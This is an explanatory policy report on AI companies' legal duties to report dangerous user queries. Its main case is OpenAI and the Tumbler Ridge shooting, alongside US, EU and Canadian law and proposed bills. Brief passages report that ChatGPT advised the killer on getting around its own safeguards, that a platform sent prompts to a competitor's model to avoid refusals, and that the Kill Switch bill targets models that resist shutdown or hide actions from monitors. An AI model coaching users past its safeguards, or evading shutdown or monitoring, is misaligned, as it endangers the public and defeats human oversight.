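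New York's law uses the same definitions but sets a shorter deadline. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe it did. As in California, the limit is 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger. A developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

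The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it was not in force in July or December 2026. The governor signed the original version in December 2025, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The state office that will administer the Act can consider adding reporting requirements, so New York may eventually require more than California does.

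### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets a much lower threshold for harm. It defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

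One death is enough, and the word "indirectly" could cover a poisoning in which the killer relied on a chatbot's answer, but an answer nobody acted on would not count.

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office. OpenAI has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which sets reporting deadlines of 10 days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to health. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty began. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply with the Act, so it would not yet have covered any answers those models gave earlier in the summer of 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's power to fine these developers began on 2 August 2026, eight days after the Journal published its report.

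The AI Act and the two state laws are mainly meant to ensure that regulators learn about failures of AI models. Even if OpenAI had to report an incident to the AI Office, the Act would not require it to give the user's name to the police.

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, comes closer to requiring OpenAI to report users. A hosting service that becomes aware of information suggesting that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened, is happening or is likely to happen must promptly inform the police or courts of the country concerned. A hosting service stores information at its users' request. ChatGPT saves users' conversations, but it is disputed whether that makes it a hosting service. The coverage of the Journal's report doesn't identify the countries where the banned users lived, so it is unclear whether this law was relevant to any of them.

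### OpenAI's standard for referral

OpenAI has no legal duty in the United States to report these users, so it decides for itself when to refer them. In February 2026 the company said it would refer a user if the case involved "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to 1News (2026), a New Zealand news service. OpenAI told the Journal in July that it refers queries when it judges the danger credible and real.

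OpenAI avoids referring users to the police too readily, partly because a police visit can be distressing, according to the Canadian site Seek Your Sounds. Requiring that the danger be imminent limits such visits. But like the emergency exception in federal law, this requirement fits a person who writes about attacking a school tomorrow better than one who is still learning how to make a weapon. By the time the second person poses an imminent danger, they may have stopped using ChatGPT or been banned, leaving OpenAI unable to see what they are doing.

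### What happened in Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two family members at home, then shot and killed six people at a school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had then considered whether to ban the user and whether to refer her to the police. They banned her, but "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met OpenAI's threshold for a referral. CGTN (2026) and Bot Mutiny, both citing earlier reporting by the Journal, said that the user had described scenarios involving gun violence and that employees had debated whether to contact the police.

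The lawsuits describe the decision as more deliberate. British Columbia's provincial government alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. No court has decided whether this is true. If it is, OpenAI identified the right person through its safeguards and reviewers, and the failure was in its standard for referring users to the police or in how its leaders applied that standard.

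The ban achieved little because the user opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who came back, but O'Leary wrote that the company found this account only after the police released the killer's name. It then gave the account to the police.

The provincial government says OpenAI representatives attended a previously arranged meeting with its officials the day after the shooting and did not mention the account. A day later, OpenAI asked for contact details for the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Seek Your Sounds reports. OpenAI says it contacted the RCMP proactively.

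### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary's letter, dated 26 February, describes looser criteria for referrals. OpenAI had recognised that a user planning violence may not reveal all of the target, means and timing in a conversation, so staff could now refer a user who left some of these out. Experts in mental health and behaviour helped assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that if OpenAI discovered the account from June 2025 today, it would refer it under the revised criteria.

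The timing makes this less reassuring. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun to revise the criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which was probably before the shooting. If so, OpenAI had a standard that would have led it to report this user, but apparently did not apply it to accounts it had already banned. Reviewing those accounts might have found her, but it would have been a large job, and O'Leary did not mention in the letter whether OpenAI considered it.

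The company promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, get better at detecting banned users who return, periodically reassess how its automated systems detect possible violence, and direct distressed users to local help. It also promised to keep working with the Canadian government on its referral criteria, and to work on being open about its reports to the police. Sam Altman later wrote in a local newspaper that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the police.

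These changes concerned violence in general, and the letter does not mention poisons or biological weapons. The lack of referrals in the Journal's report could mean that few of those users seemed dangerous even under the looser criteria, or that OpenAI's staff handled weapons queries separately from threats of violence. The coverage doesn't give enough detail to tell which.

### A duty that courts could create

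Legal duties can also come from the common law, under which a person or company that carelessly causes harm may have to pay compensation. There is usually no duty to protect someone from a third person's crime, but courts have made exceptions for certain relationships. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim.

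Victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting and their families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the killer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports that teachers, students and a principal filed further complaints on 2 September 2026, alleging that OpenAI made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the cases and denied having the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has. *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that the unredacted version of OpenAI's argument became public on 7 December, weeks after the company filed the motion.

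The comparison with a psychotherapist gives both sides some support. Some users confide in ChatGPT as they might in a therapist, and OpenAI, like a therapist, sometimes learns of a danger nobody else knows about. But a therapist knows the patient, has training in judging threats and sees a limited number of people. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, most of whom its staff will never hear of. The argument for a duty is stronger when human reviewers have read the conversations and discussed calling the police, as they did in this case.

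OpenAI also defends ChatGPT's behaviour, saying that it refused the killer's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. After a series of safe-completions, she complained about the newer version and wrote that she would switch to another AI model. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 per cent. But *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT had advised her on getting around its safeguards, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*.

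The refusals suggest that ChatGPT often withheld help, but they could also count against OpenAI, because 1,800 refused prompts from one person are a strong warning sign. Reports of OpenAI's argument don't specify how many of them came from the second account, which the company failed to notice until after the shooting.

The court may never rule on whether California law imposes a duty to warn. OpenAI wants the cases heard in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are, according to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026). A Canadian court would probably apply Canadian law, and its decision would not bind American courts. In Florida, a woman sued OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI similarly argues in that case that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according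 to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

Corley's order of 3 December will let outsiders examine some of the evidence. She refused to keep the killer's conversations secret where the court papers quote them, and allowed OpenAI to remove only specific guidance on weapons and references to living people. The parties still have to settle what happens to the complete logs.

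### One case under every rule

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT how to make a poison and receives a detailed answer. OpenAI bans the account, and nobody is harmed. In a second version, the user also writes that the poison is for a relative.

| Rule | No stated purpose | Stated intention to harm a relative |
|---|---|---|
| Stored Communications Act, if it covers ChatGPT | The emergency exception probably doesn't apply | OpenAI may report the user if it believes there is an emergency |
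| Federal law on child sexual abuse material | No duty | No duty |
| California's SB 53 | No duty | No duty |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | No duty | No duty |
| EU AI Act | No duty | No duty |
| EU Digital Services Act, if it covers ChatGPT | Probably no duty | Probably a duty, if the threat seems genuine and concerns an EU country |
| OpenAI's standard in June 2025 | No referral | A referral only if the danger seems credible and imminent |
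| OpenAI's revised standard | Probably no referral | Probably a referral, if the threat seems credible |

The user's threat makes no difference under SB 53, the RAISE Act or the AI Act, because the reporting duties in all three depend on what has happened rather than on what the user intends. In the United States, the threat mainly gives OpenAI clearer legal permission to contact the authorities, but whether it does so depends on its own policy.

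If the relative died, the AI Act could require OpenAI to report the death to the AI Office, provided ChatGPT's answer had contributed to it. SB 53 would still not require a report. The family could also sue, and a court would have to decide whether OpenAI had a duty to warn.

The second version resembles the exchange from early 2026 in which a user reportedly spoke of using a toxin against family. OpenAI had probably loosened its referral criteria by then. The user had revealed a target and a means, and under the looser criteria staff could make a referral even without a date for the attack. American law left the decision to OpenAI, but it seems the company should have made a referral under its own criteria unless staff had good reason to think the threat was not serious.

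## Should companies have to report such queries?

A law that took this decision away from OpenAI could require the company to report on its model or on its users. In the first case, OpenAI would tell a regulator that ChatGPT can help someone make a weapon, or has already done so, and the regulator could press for better safeguards. In the second, OpenAI would give the police a user's name and conversation so that they could investigate.

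Either duty can apply without the other. If ChatGPT gave dangerous answers to 40 people, OpenAI could tell a regulator without naming any of them. If ChatGPT refused to help a user who had threatened to poison someone, there would be no fault to report, but the police might still want to know about the user. People who complain that OpenAI did not tell the authorities may mean either kind of report. Congress has mostly considered reports about models, while the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada started an argument about reporting users.

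### The three federal bills

Three bills in the US House of Representatives would require companies to report AI incidents. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsors the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), whose text dates from June. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on 23 July with five co-sponsors, three of them Democrats. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) with Moran the same day. The Journal published its report two days later.

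| | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger most relevant to a query | A model's ability to help people make weapons, or a near miss | Harm from a danger to more than 50 people | Unintended conduct by a model that kills at least 10 people |
| Recipient and deadline | Commerce Department, 7 days | Commerce Department, 72 hours | Department of Homeland Security, 15 days |
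| Maximum penalty | $2 million a day | $1 million a day | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order |
| Would it have covered the Journal's cases? | Possibly, if an answer could have helped with a weapon that threatened many people | No, as nobody reported any harm | No |

Moran's bill comes closest to requiring this. A company would have to report that a model can help people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons they could not otherwise have made, if the danger to national security or public safety could be serious. This duty depends on what the model can do, so it would apply even if no user had asked a dangerous question. OpenAI might have met it for GPT-5 with one report that repeated much of the system card.

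A clause on near misses could apply to individual conversations. It covers cases where serious harm was reasonably likely and was avoided only for reasons unrelated to the developer's safeguards, such as "the absence of capability or intent on the part of a user". If ChatGPT gave a usable answer about a contagious pathogen to someone who lacked the skill to follow it, OpenAI might have to report that within seven days.

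But the clause is hard to apply. Harm hardly seems "reasonably likely" from a user who never intended any, so the Commerce Department would have to explain how far companies should disregard intent. OpenAI could also argue that its ban was a safeguard that helped prevent the harm, even if the ban came after the answer. Most answers about poisons would probably fall outside the clause anyway, because a plan to kill one person rarely threatens national security or the wider public.

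The AI Incident Reporting Act would also make it harder to separate reports on models from reports on users. A report would have to include "any known or suspected threat actor", and the Commerce Department could share the report with the police and intelligence agencies. The phrase comes from cybersecurity, where it usually means a hacker or hacking group, but it could describe a ChatGPT user. OpenAI might then have to name someone it would not have referred to the police. The bill does not amend the Stored Communications Act, so if that law covers ChatGPT, companies would need guidance on whether they could attach the user's conversation to a report.

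Companies would get substantial protection in return. Their reports would be exempt from public records laws, and nobody could use a report as evidence against the company that filed it. Governments could act on a report to prevent harm but could not use it to regulate or punish the developer, except for breaking the reporting rules. These protections would give companies less reason to hide a failure, but a regulator who learned of dangerous answers from a report would need independent evidence to penalise the developer for them. The Commerce Department would tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs about each report, within 48 hours if it concerned an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm and within 30 days otherwise.

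The FRONTIER Act defines a critical safety incident in almost the same way as California's SB 53, and sets the same 24-hour deadline for telling the police about one that puts lives in imminent danger. Under that definition, even an expert-level answer about a pathogen would not count as a critical safety incident if nobody acted on it.

The bill's independent assessors might have revealed more about the Journal's cases. The largest developers would have to open their records and systems to a licensed assessor, who would report to the Commerce Department at least every six months. The bill leaves much of the assessor's method to later regulations, so it does not guarantee that assessors would read real conversations.

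The AI Kill Switch Act is about models that act on their own. Ted Lieu's office connects it to the Hugging Face breach in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Companies would have to report a model that resisted a shutdown, hid its actions from monitors or pursued a goal nobody had intended. The bill's examples of lost control include disobeying the developer in a "high-stakes context", and a lawyer might argue that a chatbot does this when it gives a forbidden answer. However, the model must also be pursuing an unintended goal, and that is a strained description of answering a question. The bill would also require companies to be able to suspend users who break their rules, as OpenAI already did.

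None of the three appears to have become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's legislative database entry *US HB9925* (2026) records no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral to two committees on 23 July. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of those bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that there was little consensus and that the president still opposed regulation.

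*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Senate Republicans blocked attempts to speed two AI safety bills to a vote. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, instead signed an accord that promises internal controls, external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings.

Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says it is unclear what form their AI legislation will take.

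### Proposals about users

No bill before Congress or Canada's Parliament appears to require AI companies to report users who ask about weapons. The nearest existing rule is in the EU's Digital Services Act, which may not cover ChatGPT.

Canada had the strongest political reason to create such a duty. After OpenAI's ban of the Tumbler Ridge killer became public, the AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that "all options are on the table", according to Future of Good's *Danger was flagged, but not reported*. In June 2026 the government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which did not include a duty to tell the police. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, welcomed the omission in *Everything All At Once* (2026). In March he had argued for openness about companies' policies instead.

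The bill would require companies to publish their criteria, "if any", for notifying the police of a risk of death or serious injury, and the number of notifications they made. The words "if any" mean that a company could have no criteria, provided it disclosed this. A new regulator could issue guidance on when services should contact the police, according to GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*. A review after five years would recommend whether to make notification compulsory. The Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* page lists the bill as at second reading, an early stage.

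Bill C-34 would also require a chatbot to break off the conversation if a user expressed an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service with a human available. The ChatGPT user who spoke of harming family members would have met this condition, but someone who asked about a pathogen without giving a reason would not. California's PAUSE Act would require operators of companion chatbots to have a system for "credible crisis expressions", according to the California State Assembly.

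A crisis service might calm someone who is angry or desperate. It would do little to stop a person who had already decided to kill, and that person would learn from the chatbot's sudden change of subject to be more careful.

### The argument over a duty to report users

Supporters of a duty to report object to leaving the decision to the company. Future of Good asks "whether a private corporation should be making this determination at all", even if its reasoning was defensible. Referring a user takes staff time and may bring the company bad publicity, while a wrong decision not to refer mostly harms other people. In the Tumbler Ridge case, British Columbia's government alleges that OpenAI's leaders overruled staff who wanted to call the police. A legal duty would have given those leaders less discretion to do so.

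The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* also objects to unsupervised decisions by American companies, but proposes a regulator with powers to examine them. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), an article on the University of Minnesota's law journals site, goes further and argues for mandatory reporting. It concedes that a law might not settle hard cases such as Tumbler Ridge, where it was unclear whether the threat was credible and imminent.

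Another argument for a duty to report is that each company sees only its own chatbot's conversations. Someone whom ChatGPT refuses may try Claude and then Grok, and only an agency that received all three reports would see that the same person kept trying. Anthropic's account of the scientists who worked on a mosquito-borne virus gives an example of such switching. Their platform sent questions to a competitor's model when Claude was likely to refuse.

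In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University in British Columbia, makes the fullest case against a duty to report. He argues that AI companies know too little about their users to judge whether they pose a threat. Specialists who assess threats consider a person's psychiatric and criminal history and access to weapons, whereas a chatbot company usually has only fragments of text. People also write about violence for novels and games or because they are upset. Companies facing penalties would report doubtful cases to protect themselves, and the police would have to sort through them. Users who feared being reported would stop discussing difficult feelings with chatbots.

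Diab adds that the police in Tumbler Ridge already knew the killer. They had visited her home several times over her mental health and had once seized guns there, which they later returned to the lawful owner. This makes it less certain that a report from OpenAI would have prevented the shooting. A report could still have helped, because the police might have treated new evidence about violence differently from what they already knew.

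*Closing the Reporting Gap* proposes that experts screen the conversations first to avoid needless police visits. Responding to a similar proposal for an independent agency, Diab writes that the agency might reduce the number of bad reports, but that it would still depend on companies scanning millions of private conversations and its staff would still know little about the user's life.

His point about scanning applies less to OpenAI, which already scans conversations for misuse. A duty to report only cases that its staff had reviewed would not by itself require more surveillance, but it could encourage it. An opinion article in the Epoch Times predicts this even of Bill C-34, because the bill carries penalties of up to 3 per cent of global revenue. Such a duty could also have the opposite effect, since a company that has to report only what it knows can reduce its obligations by monitoring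 less.

According to The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026), Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, thinks Canada could require companies to notify the police of threats. But she says reporting every suspicion is "just not workable".

Most of this debate is about threats of violence, but weapons queries raise a somewhat different problem. A monitor can recognise that a question is about altering a virus more easily than it can tell a real threat from a joke. The purpose of the question is often harder to identify, so a broad duty to report would lead to many reports about biologists and doctors. A student might reasonably decide not to ask about a toxin for fear of a police visit.

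A duty to report could also push users towards open-weight models, which they can run privately. After ChatGPT withheld help, the Tumbler Ridge killer wrote that she would switch to another AI model, according to OpenAI. Determined attackers have the strongest reason to switch, so a duty to report would probably be better at finding impulsive people than careful ones.

Whether reports would overwhelm the police depends on the stage at which the duty applies. Suppose an investigator spends eight hours on each report and works 2,000 hours a year. The Journal's "hundreds" of banned users, taken as 500, would need two investigators:

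500 × 8 = 4,000 hours, or 2 investigators for a year

If a company instead passed on 10,000 unreviewed flags, the work would be 20 times greater:

10,000 × 8 = 80,000 hours, or 40 investigators for a year

If about one in every 1,000 of a monitor's flags is a real danger, those 40 investigators would find ten dangerous conversations. Human review before a report therefore makes a reporting duty manageable, but a company that faces a heavy fine for missing someone dangerous has a reason to report first and review less.

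### Bank and child-abuse reports

Diab compares such reporting with what Canadian law already requires of banks, which must report suspicious transactions, and of internet companies, which must report child sexual abuse material. The United States has similar systems for both, and each has produced an enormous number of reports.

American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. The law protects an institution from lawsuits by customers it reports, and forbids it to tell them about the reports. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed some of its members and found that their systems had produced about 16 million alerts in 2017, from which the banks filed about 640,000 reports. Among banks that kept track, a median of 4 per cent of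 reports led to an inquiry from law enforcement.

Alerts that became reports: 640,000 ÷ 16,000,000 = 4%

Alerts that led to an inquiry: 4% × 4% = 0.16%, or about one in 625

The second result is rough, because it multiplies a total by a median. It probably also understates how useful the reports were, because investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank, and banks have an interest in making the system look wasteful. Even so, bank staff had already dismissed 96 per cent of the alerts, and most of the rest brought no inquiry.

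The duty has not made every bank vigilant either. In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay about $3 billion after leaving most of its transactions unmonitored for years. A reporting law depends on the company's own monitoring, so it needs inspectors who can check that monitoring.

Reports of child sexual abuse go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, whose CyberTipline received 36.2 million in 2023, most of them about users outside the United States. Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found in 2024 that police officers struggled to tell which reports were urgent, partly because many companies left out important details. Estimates they collected suggested that 5 to 8 per cent of reports in the United States led to an arrest. The reports have also led police to children in danger, a benefit the arrest rate does not measure.

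A mistaken report can seriously harm the person reported. In 2022 the *New York Times* described a father in San Francisco who had photographed his young son's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures, and the company reported him. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google still refused to restore his account.

Software finds much child-abuse material by comparing files with a list of known illegal images, and possessing such an image is itself a crime. Nobody could compile a similar list for questions about biology, and asking one is rarely an offence. Diab's distinction between detecting a crime and predicting one therefore holds for most child-abuse reports. It is weaker for the enticement of minors, which American companies must also report and often have to recognise from conversation alone.

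Banks' reports of suspicious payments more closely resemble reports of weapons queries. A suspicious payment may be legal, and its meaning may become clear only when an investigator connects it with payments at other banks. This supports collecting reports from several AI companies in one place. There should also be far fewer reports of weapons queries than of suspicious payments if companies report only cases a specialist has examined.

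The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution limits what Congress could require. It restricts government searches, and a company that searches private messages because the law compels it may count as the government's agent. Defendants could then try to exclude the evidence. The child-abuse law avoids much of this problem because it requires companies to report what they find but not to search. A law on weapons queries would probably need the same limit, and a company could then stop monitoring unless another rule required safeguards.

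### Possible designs

Lawmakers don't have to choose between no duty and a duty to report everyone. The main alternatives would treat the Journal's users differently:

| Design | User who threatens to poison a relative | User who asks about a pathogen and gives no purpose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report stated intent | The police receive a report | No report | Careful attackers hide their purpose |
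| Specialist clearing house | Specialists decide whether to tell the police | Specialists see the case if the company's reviewers are worried | Private conversations go to another organisation |
| Anonymised counts | The case adds one to a published total | The case adds one to a published total | Nobody investigates the user |
| Sharing among companies | Other companies can watch for the user | Other companies can watch for the user | A mistake can follow the user to every chatbot |

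A duty to report based on stated intent would apply when a user both expressed a wish to hurt someone and sought the means. It would spare nearly all researchers and produce few reports. Anthropic has observed that capable attackers make their work look harmless, which is a strong objection to such a rule for biological weapons. The objection is weaker for poisons, because someone careless about what they type can still poison a relative. Since OpenAI says most of the queries concerned poisons, the rule might have caught some of the most urgent cases in the Journal's report. It would still need an exception for obvious fiction and jokes, which would require some human judgement.

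A specialist clearing house could handle the cases in which the science is alarming but the user has given no motive. Canada's financial intelligence agency already decides which of the suspicious transactions reported by banks to pass to the police. A clearing house for weapons queries could employ biologists and threat assessors, whom an ordinary police force lacks, and could notice when several companies reported the same person. Diab's objection that it would lack context is only partly convincing, because it could be allowed to ask the police what they already knew. That would improve its judgement but further reduce privacy, so the law would have to limit how long it kept reports that proved groundless.

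Published counts carry the least risk for users, but they are useful only if they cover the right things. The Canadian bill would require companies to publish the number of times they notify police. That number would apparently have been zero for the users in the Journal's report, so the public would not have learned about the hundreds of bans. The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department to send Congress anonymised information about critical safety incidents each year from 2028, but that information would also omit these cases. It would be more informative to publish how many users were banned over weapons queries, how many of them had received a detailed answer, and how many the company had referred. Separate figures for poisons and pathogens would show whether the more dangerous category was growing.

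Companies could share warnings with each other without involving the government. Anthropic did this when it told other AI companies about the platform that had used their models. Sharing the method someone used to get past a safeguard raises few privacy concerns and lets every company fix the weakness. Sharing names is more troubling, since one company's false positive could cut a legitimate researcher off from all the leading models, and the researcher might never learn why. Companies may also hesitate to coordinate after four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September, alleging that a joint slowdown in AI development broke competition law, as Lau and colleagues report. Congress could reduce that legal doubt by stating which safety information competitors may share.

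Diab would rather have governments negotiate voluntary standards with each company, with help from the police and mental health experts. He cites assurances that Sam Altman gave Solomon in early March 2026, including a promise that OpenAI would re-examine past cases under its new criteria and consider whether to report any. The users banned in 2025 for weapons queries might have been among those cases. More than four months later, the Journal reported that OpenAI had not told the authorities about the users in its article. OpenAI may have reviewed them and found no credible threat, or it may have reviewed only threats of violence. Outsiders have no way to find out which under a voluntary promise, but a law could require the company to show a regulator its reasons.
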